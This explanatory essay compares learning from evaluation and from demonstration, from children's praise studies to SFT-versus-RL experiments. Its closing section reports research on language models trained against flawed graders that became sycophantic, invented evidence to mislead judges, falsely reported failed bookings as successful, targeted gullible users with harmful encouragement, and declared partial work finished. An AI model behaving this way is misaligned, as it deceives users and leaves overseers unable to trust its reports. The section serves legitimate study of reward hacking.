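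Both results have other possible explanations. The rewarded children probably ate more of the vegetable during the study, which gave them more chances to get used to the taste. The boys may have expected the adults to find out what they did. Ho and colleagues also mention that children tend to adopt their mothers' rules when the mothers give mild, infrequent feedback, but easygoing children may need less feedback. They acknowledge that researchers have seldom tested the mechanism directly on praise and punishment, and that much of their evidence comes from studies of imitation.

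Praise is informative only if the teacher would not have given it to bad work. In *Young Children Use Statistical Evidence to Infer the Informativeness of Praise* (2018), Mika Asaba and colleagues tested whether young children understand this. Children saw one teacher praise good drawings selectively and another praise good and bad ones alike. They gave more weight to the selective teacher's praise when judging work they couldn't see.

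This is an advantage over adding up marks. A pupil who knows that the substitute teacher never checks references can conclude that his giving her a ten for an essay with invented ones is no evidence about whether inventing them is acceptable. But she has to know what he overlooks, and she can't find that out from his marks alone.

The same words can mean opposite things. The psychologist Wulf-Uwe Meyer found that people took praise as a good sign and criticism as a bad one when they thought the teacher didn't know how able they were. Ho and colleagues report that the pattern reversed when people thought the teacher did know. Praise for modest work may then suggest that the teacher expected no better, and criticism may suggest that she expected more.

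### Punishment that does no harm

If a punishment is mainly a message, it shouldn't need to hurt. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) examined this idea in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, using everyday offenses in four experiments. One offense, according to Szanton, Martin and colleagues (2024), was constantly eating a coworker's lunch. People expected harmless punishments that conveyed a message to work as well as harmful ones, and in some situations preferred the harmless ones. They also looked for the message in a punishment and expected offenders to learn more when it was easy to infer.

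Mott and Solomon (2025) distinguished a punishment's target from what the recipient believed the target was. Some punishments were aimed at what the person had done, and others at the kind of person he was. When a recipient mistook one for the other, people's predictions of his behavior followed his mistaken belief rather than the actual target.

Both sets of results suggest that people may expect too much of punishment. In cooperation experiments, players decide how much to contribute to others at their own expense. *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment* (2024) reports the result in its title. A selfish player can learn from disapproval what the others want, but he may have known that already. The effect on his payoff may be the only part of the punishment that matters to him.

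However, punishment can teach less when the punisher profits from it. In *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, Alam and Rai (2025) paid bystanders to punish players, and the punished players then contributed less to others. Alam and Rai argue that punishment is weaker evidence of social norms when the punisher profits, because he may be doing it for the money. A pupil might likewise learn little about good essays from a teacher who had to fail a fixed number of them.

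Observers can reasonably disagree about what a punishment means. Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2025), in *What people learn from punishment*, measured what people concluded from watching an authority punish somebody, and built a model that reproduces their conclusions. In the model, people try to explain the authority's action as they would explain anybody else's, so the same punishment can teach some of them a norm and convince others that the authority isn't legitimate.

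### Showing a task and doing it

People can also communicate through demonstrations. The preschoolers with the squeaking toy assumed that a teacher had chosen what to show them, and adults do make such choices when they demonstrate a task. In *Showing versus Doing* (2016), Ho and other colleagues had people move through a grid of colored tiles to a goal. Some colors were safe, others took points away, and only the person moving knew which were which. One group just had to earn points, while the other knew that someone would watch their moves to learn about the colors.

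People who only wanted points had no reason to stray from a convenient safe route. A watcher can't tell from such a route whether someone who walks around a blue tile is avoiding it or just doesn't need to cross it. People who were demonstrating the task tended to go out of their way to step on safe tiles, which showed that those colors were harmless. A standard algorithm for inferring goals from behavior also recovered the colors' values better from these demonstrations, even though it treated them as ordinary attempts to earn points.

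The detours help a learner that infers their purpose, but one that only copies the moves would copy the detours too and walk over blue tiles for no reason. Supervised fine-tuning has the same weakness in principle, since the model learns to reproduce the words whether the writer chose them to do the task or to explain it.

Some theories of how human culture evolved include approval as well as demonstration. Laureano Castro and Miguel Toro argued in 2004 that culture could build up once parents could approve or disapprove of what their children had learned. Michelle Kline included evaluative feedback among the types of teaching in her 2015 review of teaching in humans and other animals, though Ho and colleagues note that she defined it more broadly than they do. Ho and colleagues find little evidence that other animals teach with evaluative feedback. Adult meerkats give their pups dead or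 disabled scorpions to practice on, but nobody has shown that the adults reward pups for good technique. The closest case may be the cowbird, because a male sings a song more often when a female responds to it with a stroke of her wing.

### Early agents trained by human reward

Computer scientists ran into the problem of positive cycles before language models made human feedback commercially important. Around 2000, Charles Isbell and colleagues built Cobot, a program that took part in an online text world and learned from users' rewards and punishments. People often stop giving feedback once a learner seems to have understood, which is reasonable if the feedback was meant as a message. But for a program that maximizes reward, as Ho and colleagues explain, silence means that the behavior no longer brings reward, so the program can unlearn what people taught it.

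Bradley Knox and Peter Stone studied the loops systematically in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2015). Human trainers gave more positive than negative reward overall. In tasks that ended when the agent reached a goal, an agent that took future rewards into account could therefore collect more reward by going round in circles than by finishing. Knox and Stone called these loops "positive circuits". Agents that considered only immediate reward avoided this problem, but Ho and colleagues note that such agents can't generalize usefully to future actions. Knox and Stone found that letting simple tasks continue after the agent reached the goal also helped, because the agent could then keep receiving reward.

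Other researchers changed how the agent interpreted the reward. Shane Griffith and colleagues (2013) and Robert Loftin and colleagues (2014) built agents that treated human feedback as evidence about which actions were correct. Trainers could keep praising good moves as they would with a dog. According to Ho and colleagues, people found these agents easier to teach.

People can also tell an agent what to do next instead of judging what it has just done. Adam Bignold and colleagues compared the two in *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*. Their participants helped an agent drive an underpowered car out of a valley, which it could only do by rolling back and forth to build up speed. Participants who recommended actions gave more accurate advice than those who evaluated the agent's actions, gave more advice in each attempt, and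 were willing to help for longer.

This only seems to contradict Lambert's goldfish test, in which judging a poem was easier than writing one. The car has only a few possible moves, so naming the right one takes no more effort than judging the last one.

RLHF combines the two interpretations of reward. The reward model is trained on raters' choices as evidence of what they prefer, and the policy is then trained to maximize the reward model's score. Since that score usually covers the whole response, the policy can't earn reward repeatedly for the same step, as the dog could. Adding up scores for individual steps might bring the problem back by rewarding a model for padding its solution with correct but pointless steps. Researchers have also tried to change how a model interprets its reward, in training experiments with deliberately flawed graders.

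## Training experiments that compare demonstrations with reward

When the grader is accurate, a model has no grading errors to exploit, so researchers can test the simpler question of whether a model that learned a task from demonstrations or from reward can still do it when the details change. Early in 2025, the evidence seemed to favor reward. Several groups have since traced much of the difference to the choice of demonstrations and to how far training moved the model from its starting point.

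### Cards and street directions

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, an open model that handles text and images, on two tasks. In the first, the model got four playing cards and had to write an equation that used each card once and equaled 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the second, the model followed written directions along city streets and had to name its turns by compass direction ("northeast") during training, but as "left" or "slightly right" in the test. Each prompt stated the current rule.

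Each task had a text version and a version with pictures. The researchers first trained the model with SFT, then continued with either RL or more SFT, using equal amounts of computation. An automatic checker supplied the reward.

| Test under the changed rule | Starting point | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, pictures | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
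| Directions, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Directions, pictures | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The figures for cards are the percentage of hands solved, and those for directions are the percentage of individual steps that were correct. RL scored higher than SFT in every row, mostly because SFT lowered accuracy. With text directions, RL raised accuracy by 11 points and SFT lowered it by almost 80. In one failure, a fine-tuned model answered "northwest" although the prompt allowed only left and right. The RL models also did poorly under the new rules. They failed on about 85% of the card hands, and their 45% accuracy per step was too low to complete more than 1% of the picture routes.

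The results differed when the rule stayed the same and only the appearance changed. After training on black suits, RL raised success on red suits from 23.6% to 41.2%, and SFT lowered it to 13.7%. When models trained in New York had to find their way in cities such as Milan and Lagos, RL raised the success rate from 16.7% to 77.8%, and SFT lowered it to 11.1%. That test has only 18 routes, so the number of successes rose from 3 to 14 with RL and fell to 2 with SFT. In both tests, RL's gain accounts for most of the gap between RL and SFT.

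RL also needed SFT to get started. When Chu and colleagues ran RL on the original model in the card game, every run failed. The model responded to requests for an equation with long, rambling answers, such as a Python program for trying all the combinations, and these earned no reward from the checker. Too much SFT was also a problem. One heavily fine-tuned model got less than 1% of steps right under the changed rule, and RL couldn't restore that ability.

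### What an exact checker can teach

The card checker gives 5 points for a correct equation. It subtracts 1 for a legal equation with the wrong total, 2 for using numbers that aren't on the cards and 3 for any other illegal answer. In one of the paper's examples, the cards are an ace, a 3, a king worth 13 and a 6, and the model outputs (1 + 6) × 3 + 13 = 24. The checker rejects the equation because the left side equals 34.

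The checker does the arithmetic itself, so it accepts every correct equation, including ones nobody wrote down in advance, and a confident tone doesn't affect the result. Trying to write whatever the checker accepts therefore leads to the same equations as trying to make 24 from the cards. A model that only pursues reward will learn to meet the criterion as a side effect. A teacher would have to look up and read every source to grade history essays this well.

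But the reward leaves open the very thing that the changed rule tested. Take the same four cards with the king worth 10. One solution is

$$3 \times 10 - 6 \times 1 = 24$$

A model that looks up the king's value in the prompt can write this, and so can a model that always uses 10. They earn the same reward throughout training. When the king is worth 13, a correct answer is

$$(13 - 1) \times 6 \div 3 = 24$$

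and the second model fails. So the reward can't have taught the model to look up the value. The model could probably already do this to some extent, and RL left the ability alone while more SFT wore it away. Red suits are a different matter, because everything the checker had rewarded on black cards was still correct on red ones. In the picture version it also took off 1.5 points for misreading the cards, so the reward trained the model to read them.

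(The paper's example prompts for the changed rule contain what looks like a slip. They set the king at 13, and then the description of the output format says that it counts as 10. If the real test prompts did the same, a model that kept using 10 was partly following instructions.)

The RL models also had the advantage of practice at trying again. After a wrong equation, the checker returned a message that it was incorrect, and the model could make another attempt, up to five in all. RL improved performance under the changed rule by 0.48 points when Chu and colleagues allowed only one attempt, and by 5.99 points when they allowed ten. These retries resemble the answer-until-correct feedback that did well in the education trials. The main SFT runs used single correct answers with no retries. Chu and colleagues also tried SFT on examples that included mistakes and the checker's messages, but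 performance under the changed rule still fell. They concluded that SFT memorizes because of the training method itself, regardless of the data.

### Varied demonstrations

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) challenged that conclusion in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*. They repeated the card experiment and added Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The Sokoban training prompts used the commands up, down, left and right, and the test prompts replaced these with others, such as the numbers 1 to 4. As SFT went on, success with the new commands usually rose briefly and then fell to nearly zero.

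Lin and colleagues tested whether the models had lost the ability to solve the puzzle or were just not following the new commands. They built a fake version in which the prompt specified numbers but the checker still accepted only the old words. The models did about as well on it as on the original puzzle, so they could still solve the puzzle but had stopped responding to the part of the prompt that never changed during training.

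The researchers fixed this by varying the instructions in the training examples. In each Sokoban example, they replaced the four commands with random words and explained them in the prompt. In the card game, they varied the values of the face cards, which Chu and colleagues had kept fixed while varying the mistakes in their examples. The models, still trained with ordinary SFT, then handled unseen commands and values much better, and their success in the fake version collapsed, as it should. A pupil whose model essays all cited university presses would likewise need more varied examples.

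Harder puzzles, such as larger grids or hands of five cards, also required demonstrations with worked reasoning. With both changes, SFT matched or beat RL on these tests. But Lin and colleagues took the reasoning from correct solutions by a model they had first trained with RL on the same tasks. Their result is good evidence that demonstrations can pass on what another model learned from reward, and weaker evidence that training with reward was unnecessary.

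The amount of data also matters. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and tested it on twelve other kinds of reasoning, from science questions to planning. RL raised the model's average score on these from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT with one correct solution per problem did about as well as RL on mathematics but worse on the other kinds of reasoning. However, the comparison was unequal because RL used eight attempts at each problem.

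Hou and colleagues then gave SFT more examples. With about 39,000 correct solutions, as many as RL had produced, SFT came close to RL on the other tasks. When they added about 98,000 solutions with wrong final answers, to match RL's total number of attempts, SFT did as well as RL or slightly better. They suggest that the wrong solutions helped because many of them contain correct steps. Larger datasets also included more of the rarer solution methods, and the fine-tuned models used those methods more on the new tasks.

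The best SFT model generalized better than the RL model. It was trained on demonstrations that came 90% from the RL-trained model and 10% from a larger model, Qwen3-14B, so here too SFT depended on earlier RL. Answer formatting may also explain some of the original gap. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, a model trained on one Qwen3-14B solution per problem scored 1.1%, far below chance. Presumably it had stopped formatting its answers so that the grading program could read them.

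Other researchers have left the demonstrations alone and changed how much each one counts. Jiang and colleagues explain the idea by rewriting SFT as a kind of RL. Suppose the model writes its own answers and gets a reward only when it happens to produce the demonstrated answer $y^*$. The training is equivalent to SFT if that reward is

$$R = \frac{1}{p(y^* \mid x)}$$

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) acts like training with a reward equal to one divided by the probability that the model gives the demonstrated answer. An answer that the model gives half the time gets a reward of 2, while one that it gives once in a thousand attempts gets 1,000, so SFT pushes the model most strongly toward the answers least like its own. Wu and others (2025) offset this effect by multiplying the loss on each token by the probability the model already gives that token, and they report better generalization. The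 likely drawback is that the model learns less from demonstrations that contain something new to it.

For models that handle images, *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) proposes the simpler remedy of filtering the demonstrations before training.

### Answers the model wrote itself

SFT may damage abilities unrelated to the new task if it pulls a model toward unfamiliar answers. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) measured this damage in *RL's Razor*. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools, then tested it on unrelated skills such as programming and common-sense reasoning. They trained dozens of models with different settings to compare SFT and RL at the same level of success on the new task. With RL, the old skills hardly changed. With SFT, the models got worse at the old skills as they improved on the new task, and the losses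 were sharpest in models trained on mathematics. Models with 7 and 14 billion parameters showed the same trade-off when trained with SFT on the science questions.

The best predictor of forgetting was how far training had moved the model's answers on the new task. Shenfeld and colleagues measured this distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probability $p_0(y)$ that the starting model gives each answer with the probability $p(y)$ after training:

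$$D(p_0 \,\|\, p) = \sum_y p_0(y) \log \frac{p_0(y)}{p(y)}$$

In a toy experiment with a small network, a curve based on this distance explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, whether the network had learned by SFT or by RL. For the language models, it explained 71%.

The toy task shows why the two methods end up at different distances. The network had to classify a handwritten digit as even or odd, and it could answer with any digit of the same parity. For a picture of a 4, RL rewarded 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 alike. In one version of SFT, the demonstrations labeled every even digit "0" and every odd digit "1", which is correct but arbitrary.

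Suppose a model gives correct answer A 60% of the time, correct answer B 10% of the time and wrong answers the remaining 30%. If it drops the wrong answers and keeps the proportions of A and B, it will give A 86% of the time and B 14%. If it instead learns from a teacher who always demonstrates B, it will end up giving only B. Either way the new model is always right, but its KL divergence from the old one is $\log_2(1/0.7) = 0.51$ bits in the first case and $\log_2(1/0.1) = 3.32$ bits in the second. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that RL with a pass-or-fail reward converges on the correct solution closest to the starting model, under idealized conditions that real neural networks don't meet exactly.

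RL isn't essential for reducing forgetting. In the toy task, the researchers calculated which correct labels were closest to what the network already did and used them as demonstrations. SFT on these labels caused even less forgetting than RL. SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained model matched RL.

Two differences between RL and SFT could explain why RL changes the model less. In RL, the model learns from its own answers, and it learns from wrong answers as well as right ones. Shenfeld and colleagues separated the effects of these differences by training on the science questions with four methods.

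| | Correct answers only | Correct and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own answers | Pass-only training: little forgetting | Standard RL: little forgetting |
| Other models' answers | SFT: more forgetting | SimPO: more forgetting |

SimPO trains a model to prefer the right answer in a pair to the wrong one. Adding wrong answers made little difference in either row, but the source of the answers mattered a great deal. This counts against the explanation of Lai and others (2025), who credited RL's resistance to forgetting to its use of wrong answers. The SFT solutions in these experiments came from DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o, which are much larger models, so they may have been especially unlike what a model with 3 billion parameters would write.

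Forgetting is also a plausible explanation for the card game results. The model could look up a rule in the prompt before fine-tuning, and SFT on prompts with a fixed rule seems to have damaged that skill. But distance from the starting model can't be the full explanation. Lin and colleagues tried keeping their fine-tuned models close to the original, which helped with changed instructions, but less than varying the prompts did.

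The papers' findings conflict less than their titles suggest. SFT does poorly when it has few examples, when the examples never vary what the learner should attend to, or when their style is unfamiliar to the model. RL does poorly when the model produces nothing worth rewarding. In their 2026 survey, Jiang and colleagues recommend combining the methods for much the same reasons. They suggest having the model learn from its own outputs to limit the damage from SFT, and adding demonstrations to RL when the model has to learn new knowledge. One method they describe switches to SFT for the hardest questions, and another gives the model the first part of a correct solution and lets it write the rest.

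### Stances before and after preference training

Unlike equations, opinions about immigration can't be checked exactly. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked models' stances on such topics through both stages of training. They used four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At intervals during training, each model answered 550 questions on 11 topics, five times each. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these classifications and agreed with 92% of them.

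SFT changed the stances quickly, and the direction depended on the data. On immigration, SFT on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, raised the 3-billion-parameter Llama model's average probability of a neutral answer by 0.38. Most of the change came in the first tenth of training. SFT on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and responses, raised neutrality by only 0.01 and support by 0.15. These shifts matched the datasets, as 72% of the relevant examples in WildChat were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. Neither dataset was meant to teach opinions. WildChat's answers came from GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid taking sides, so the model may have learned a way of answering more than a set of values.

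Bhatia and colleagues then trained the models on two common sets of human or machine preferences, and they report that the stances barely moved. This slightly understates the change in one set of runs, where support for action on climate change rose by 0.20 with one method and 0.27 with another, both more than the 0.15 they count as an effect of SFT on Alpaca. But the changes were smaller on most topics and with most methods.

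They attribute this to the datasets, in which preferred and rejected answers differ mostly in style or length and hardly at all in stance. If supportive and critical answers are preferred equally often, neither stance receives more reward, and training doesn't change the balance between them.

To test this, the researchers had another model write one supportive and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. In one version of the data, the supportive answer was always preferred, and in the other it was always rejected. They compared PPO, DPO and SimPO. PPO is the usual RL algorithm in RLHF. DPO and SimPO skip the reward model and train directly on the pairs, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

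| Method | Change in support for immigration when supportive answers were preferred |
|---|---|
| PPO | 0.00 |
| SimPO | +0.15 |
| DPO | +0.53 |

So a wider gap changed the model's stances, but only with some methods. When the preferred answers opposed immigration, DPO moved the model only part of the way, and PPO lowered support by only 0.02. Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's small effect to its penalty for drifting from the starting model, and a weaker penalty allowed more change. A shortage of supportive answers to reward is unlikely to be the cause, because the model already gave them fairly often.

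PPO is also the only one of the three methods that is evaluative in Sutton and Barto's sense. DPO and SimPO use the same pairs of responses whatever the model would have written, so they are closer to instruction that includes a bad example. The model's stances therefore moved most when it learned from other models' text and least when a grader scored its own. Bhatia and colleagues mention a 2026 post by Josh Engels and others, *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, which reports that SFT also has the dominant effect on safety behavior.

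### Four differences at once

Comparisons of SFT with RL usually change several factors at once: who wrote the answers, how much of each answer the feedback covers, whether the learner sees errors, and whether the grader is sound. Some of the experiments make it possible to separate these factors.

| Training | Who wrote the answers | What the feedback covers | What happens to wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
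| SFT, Chu and colleagues | An expert | Every token | Left out |
| RL, Chu and colleagues | The model | The whole attempt | Get a low score |
| Pass-only training, Shenfeld and colleagues | The model | The whole answer | Left out |
| SimPO, Shenfeld and colleagues | Other models | The whole answer, in pairs | Made less likely than right ones |
| SFT on all attempts, Hou and colleagues | An RL-trained copy or a larger model | Every token | Copied like the right ones |

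The evidence is clearest on how it matters who wrote the answers a model trains on. In Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments, models that learned from their own answers forgot little, whether or not those answers included errors. Hou and colleagues found that a model generalized better when trained on solutions from an RL-trained copy of itself than on solutions from the larger Qwen3-14B. Good demonstrations for a particular learner may be those close to what that learner could write unaided.

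The effect of denser feedback is harder to determine. Pass-only training amounts to SFT on the model's own correct answers, yet it behaved like RL, so feedback on every token doesn't in itself cause forgetting. *Reasoning Before Translation* (An, Jungo and colleagues, 2026) used the same reference translations of Swiss laws for both SFT and RL. In SFT, small models were trained to reproduce the references. In RL, a program scored the models' own translations by how many short strings of characters they shared with the references. A score contains much less information than a reference translation, yet RL gave better results for all three models. The comparison wasn't entirely even, because the RL models also had to write out their reasoning first, and the score used to train them was one of the four final measures. The test also used the same kind of legal text as the training.

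Errors seem to matter more for learning the task than for keeping old skills. Jiang and colleagues describe a study in which penalizing wrong answers, without rewarding right ones, often matched or beat standard RL at reasoning. In Hou and colleagues' experiment, adding wrong solutions helped even though they were not marked as wrong.

None of these experiments varied how accurate the grader was. The card game had an exact checker, and the science and mathematics problems had known answers. The translation score was cruder, because a correct translation in different words would lose marks. If the card checker had looked only at whether an equation ended in "= 24", the false equation (1 + 6) × 3 + 13 = 24 would have earned five points. The model was already writing equations like that, so RL could have rewarded them from the start, and staying close to the starting model would not have prevented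 this.

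## Training experiments with a flawed grader

Researchers can measure how much a model exploits a flawed grader if they know the right answers themselves. They have tried this with fallible human raters and with automatic checks that miss some mistakes.

### How a preference for agreement grows in training

Sycophancy is telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. For example, if a user asks a chatbot whether muscle turns into fat when people stop exercising, and adds that she thinks it does, the model may agree even though she is wrong. Sycophancy often gets worse in the training that should make a model more helpful. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how this happens in two steps.

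The trouble starts when the reward model learns from raters' choices. Suppose raters prefer an answer that agrees with the user to one that corrects her 60% of the time. Under the standard model of such choices, the agreeing answer gets a reward that is higher by the logarithm of the odds, $\ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41$. Shapira and colleagues average this quantity over all pairs in which one answer agrees and the other corrects:

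$$B = \text{average of } \ln \frac{P}{1-P}$$

Here $P$ is the probability that a rater prefers the agreeing answer. If $B$ is positive, agreeing answers get a higher average reward than corrections. (This assumes that the reward model can fit the raters' choices exactly. Otherwise $B$ has to exceed a margin for error.)

$B$ can be negative even when raters prefer agreement most of the time. Suppose they prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but in the tenth pair the agreeing answer is dangerous and they prefer it only 1% of the time. The agreeing answer still wins 54% of all comparisons. But the strong preference against it in the tenth pair outweighs the mild preferences for it in the other nine, so $B$ is $0.9 \times 0.41 - 0.1 \times 4.60 = -0.09$ and the reward slightly favors corrections.

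Reinforcement learning then amplifies whatever difference the reward model has learned. The formula for the model that invented sources applies here too, except that the rewards now vary within each kind of answer. Training multiplies the odds of agreeing by

$$\frac{\text{average of } e^{r/\beta} \text{ over agreeing answers}}{\text{average of } e^{r/\beta} \text{ over corrections}}$$

where $r$ is the reward, $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty for drifting, and both averages cover the answers that the starting model would give. Sycophancy rises if this ratio is above 1. When the penalty is strong, that simply means that agreeing answers have the higher average reward. When it is weak, the few answers with the highest rewards matter most. For example, suppose every agreeing answer gets a reward of 1, while nine corrections in ten get 0 and an unusually good one gets 3. With $\beta = 2$,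 training raises the odds of agreeing by 22%. With $\beta = 0.5$, it cuts them by more than four-fifths, because the good correction takes over.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may favor agreement because it seems kinder or because they share the user's misconception. If shared misconceptions are an important cause, the bias should be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, but the researchers haven't tested this. Collecting prompts from both sides of a debate wouldn't remove the bias, because a reward model can learn to favor agreement with whoever is asking.

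One experiment measured how often reward models favor agreement with the user over accuracy. It used factual questions in which the user suggests an answer or doubts the model's. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers that sided with the user and 64 that put accuracy first. Public reward models trained on human preferences scored the answers. The accuracy-first answers had the higher average reward on most prompts, but the agreeing answers did on roughly 30% to 40%. Three reward models, ranging from 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, gave similar results.

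The percentages are rough. The model wrote the two sets of answers under different instructions, so the answers may also have differed in length or confidence, which can affect a reward model's scores. One of the sample prompts asks for the model's favorite color and suggests blue, which is not a misconception.

Shapira and colleagues then tested whether the bias predicts the effect of optimization. They had another model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of candidates grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward had favored agreement and fell on those where it had favored correction. This isn't very surprising, because they used the same reward model to measure the bias and to select the answers. But the bias predicted the result even though they had measured it on answers that a different model was instructed to write. An RL-trained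 model was also more sycophantic than the fine-tuned model it came from, although that is only one pair of models.

Their proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty $\lambda$ from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. When the ratio above is greater than 1, the right size is

$$\lambda = \beta \ln(\text{ratio})$$

and otherwise it is zero. In the example with $\beta = 2$, the penalty is 0.40, which reduces the reward for agreeing from 1 to 0.60 and leaves the odds where they started. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the models that are no more sycophantic than the starting model, this one is closest to the result of ordinary RLHF. A model that was already sycophantic will stay that way, though. Developers would also need a program that detects agreement, and training could exploit its mistakes in turn. They haven't trained a model with this penalty, but Papadatos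 and Freedman reduced sycophancy with a similar one in 2024 when choosing the best of several answers.

### Raters who can't find the mistake

As Schulman pointed out, raters may approve a wrong answer because it sounds right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. One model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Another wrote code to solve programming problems. Both had about 7 billion parameters, which is small by today's standards.

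The researchers trained the reading model against two reward models, one based on judgments of similar arguments and the other on general chatbot preferences. They had too few human ratings for a programming reward model, so they used two simple tests whose results matched raters' verdicts nearly as well as raters' verdicts matched each other. They hired 35 people to judge the reading answers and 10 students to judge the programs. They didn't tell the judges whether an output came from before or after RLHF, and they paid them more for correct verdicts.

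| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong outputs that judges approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

The share of correct outputs barely rose in any of the three. In the first row, the judges ended up wrong more than half the time, which is worse than random guessing. Some of the model's arguments for wrong answers relied on made-up evidence, like the pupil's essay with two invented books.

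The judges had only three minutes for a passage of about 5,000 tokens and ten minutes for a program, and they would presumably have caught more errors with an hour. But the task-specific reward model was trained on ratings from people who had no time limit, and the judges' error rate still rose more with it than with the general reward model. Careful initial ratings didn't prevent the model from learning to produce arguments that misled hurried judges.

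Wen and colleagues also tested a method for detecting misleading models. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did no better than chance on Wen and colleagues' own models. A method that detects deliberately trained misbehavior may therefore miss misbehavior that arises by accident.

### Users who reward bad advice

Chatbot companies can also collect free ratings from users, who may want something other than accuracy. OpenAI, for example, used such ratings in training its 2025 update to GPT-4o. Williams, Carroll and colleagues simulated this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), using language models to play the users and give a thumbs up or thumbs down. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model. Before this training, it had already gone through safety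 training and behaved well in nearly all of their settings.

This changed after only a few rounds of training. The model learned to claim that a booking had succeeded when it had failed and the user couldn't see the error. It learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or steal, because these users rewarded encouragement. It also came to agree with even the most extreme political views.

Few real users would reward this, so the researchers made most of the simulated users in the drugs and theft conversations prefer good advice. The others had background descriptions that implied they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage those users and to behave appropriately with everyone else.

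Such a model is hard to catch by sampling its conversations. Someone who reads its conversations with 50 random users has a 36% chance of finding no susceptible users among them. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the trained models often scored no worse than before, and some scored better.

Williams and colleagues also tried two remedies. Mixing safety examples into the training did little to reduce the harmful behavior but improved scores on safety tests, which could give developers false confidence. Using another language model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, but in some runs the model learned subtler manipulation instead.

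The simulated users were exaggerated, and their descriptions probably made the susceptible ones easier to spot than real ones would be. Williams and colleagues admit that some of the feedback is unrealistic but argue that a small minority of such users would be enough to produce the effect. The experiment supports that argument only if the model can identify those users.

### Automatic checks

Flattery doesn't affect a program that tests for correctness, but the program can still accept a wrong answer. Shapira and colleagues point out that a check that rewards wrong answers was badly specified and can be repaired, whereas a reward model that favors agreement may accurately record what raters like, so correcting it means overruling the raters.

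Exploitation of an automatic measure is also easier to spot than exploitation of human raters, provided someone reads the output. Wen and colleagues mention a 2017 summarization model that scored highly on an automatic measure with summaries people could barely read. Anyone who looked at them could see the problem. When a model exploits raters, it has misled the people who ought to notice. However, developers use automatic checks on long technical tasks where nobody reads most of the output.

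Some developers use a language model as the judge, and such a judge has weaknesses of both kinds. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained a very small model on school mathematics with a slightly larger one as the judge. The judge was given the correct answers, but the trained model learned to produce responses that the judge wrongly accepted, and its true accuracy collapsed.

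Shortly before the collapse was complete, small changes to the model had begun to change its reward a lot. Ackermann and colleagues argue that this is a warning sign, because if the real quality of answers changes gradually, a reward that jumps after a tiny change is probably a grader error. They therefore penalized the size of the gradient, which steers training away from sharp peaks in reward. This worked better than the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, whether the grader was a reward model, a fixed rule or a judge. However, their theory doesn't cover graders that are wrong over a wide range of answers. A grader's general bias toward agreement could be such an error, with no sharp peak to avoid.

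Errors in automatic checks are common. In *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026) examined a public collection of about 15,000 training tasks for terminal agents, which are language models that operate a computer by typing commands. Their screening program flagged at least one problem in more than 60% of the tasks, such as a weak test or a test that didn't match the instructions.

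In an early experiment on a different and also unfiltered collection, they gave partial credit:

$$r = 0.5 \times \text{share of tests passed} + 0.5 \times \text{bonus for passing all}$$

An agent that passes eight tests out of ten and stops gets a reward of 0.4, much less than 1 but better than nothing. The model, Qwen3-8B, had first gone through supervised fine-tuning on about 13,600 demonstrations from a narrow range of sources. During RL, its reward and its scores on new tasks of the same kind rose, but its performance on outside benchmarks fell. Its responses also became shorter, and Yao and colleagues found that it was mostly doing part of a job and then declaring it finished. A developer who looked only at the reward and the scores on similar tasks would have concluded that training was working.

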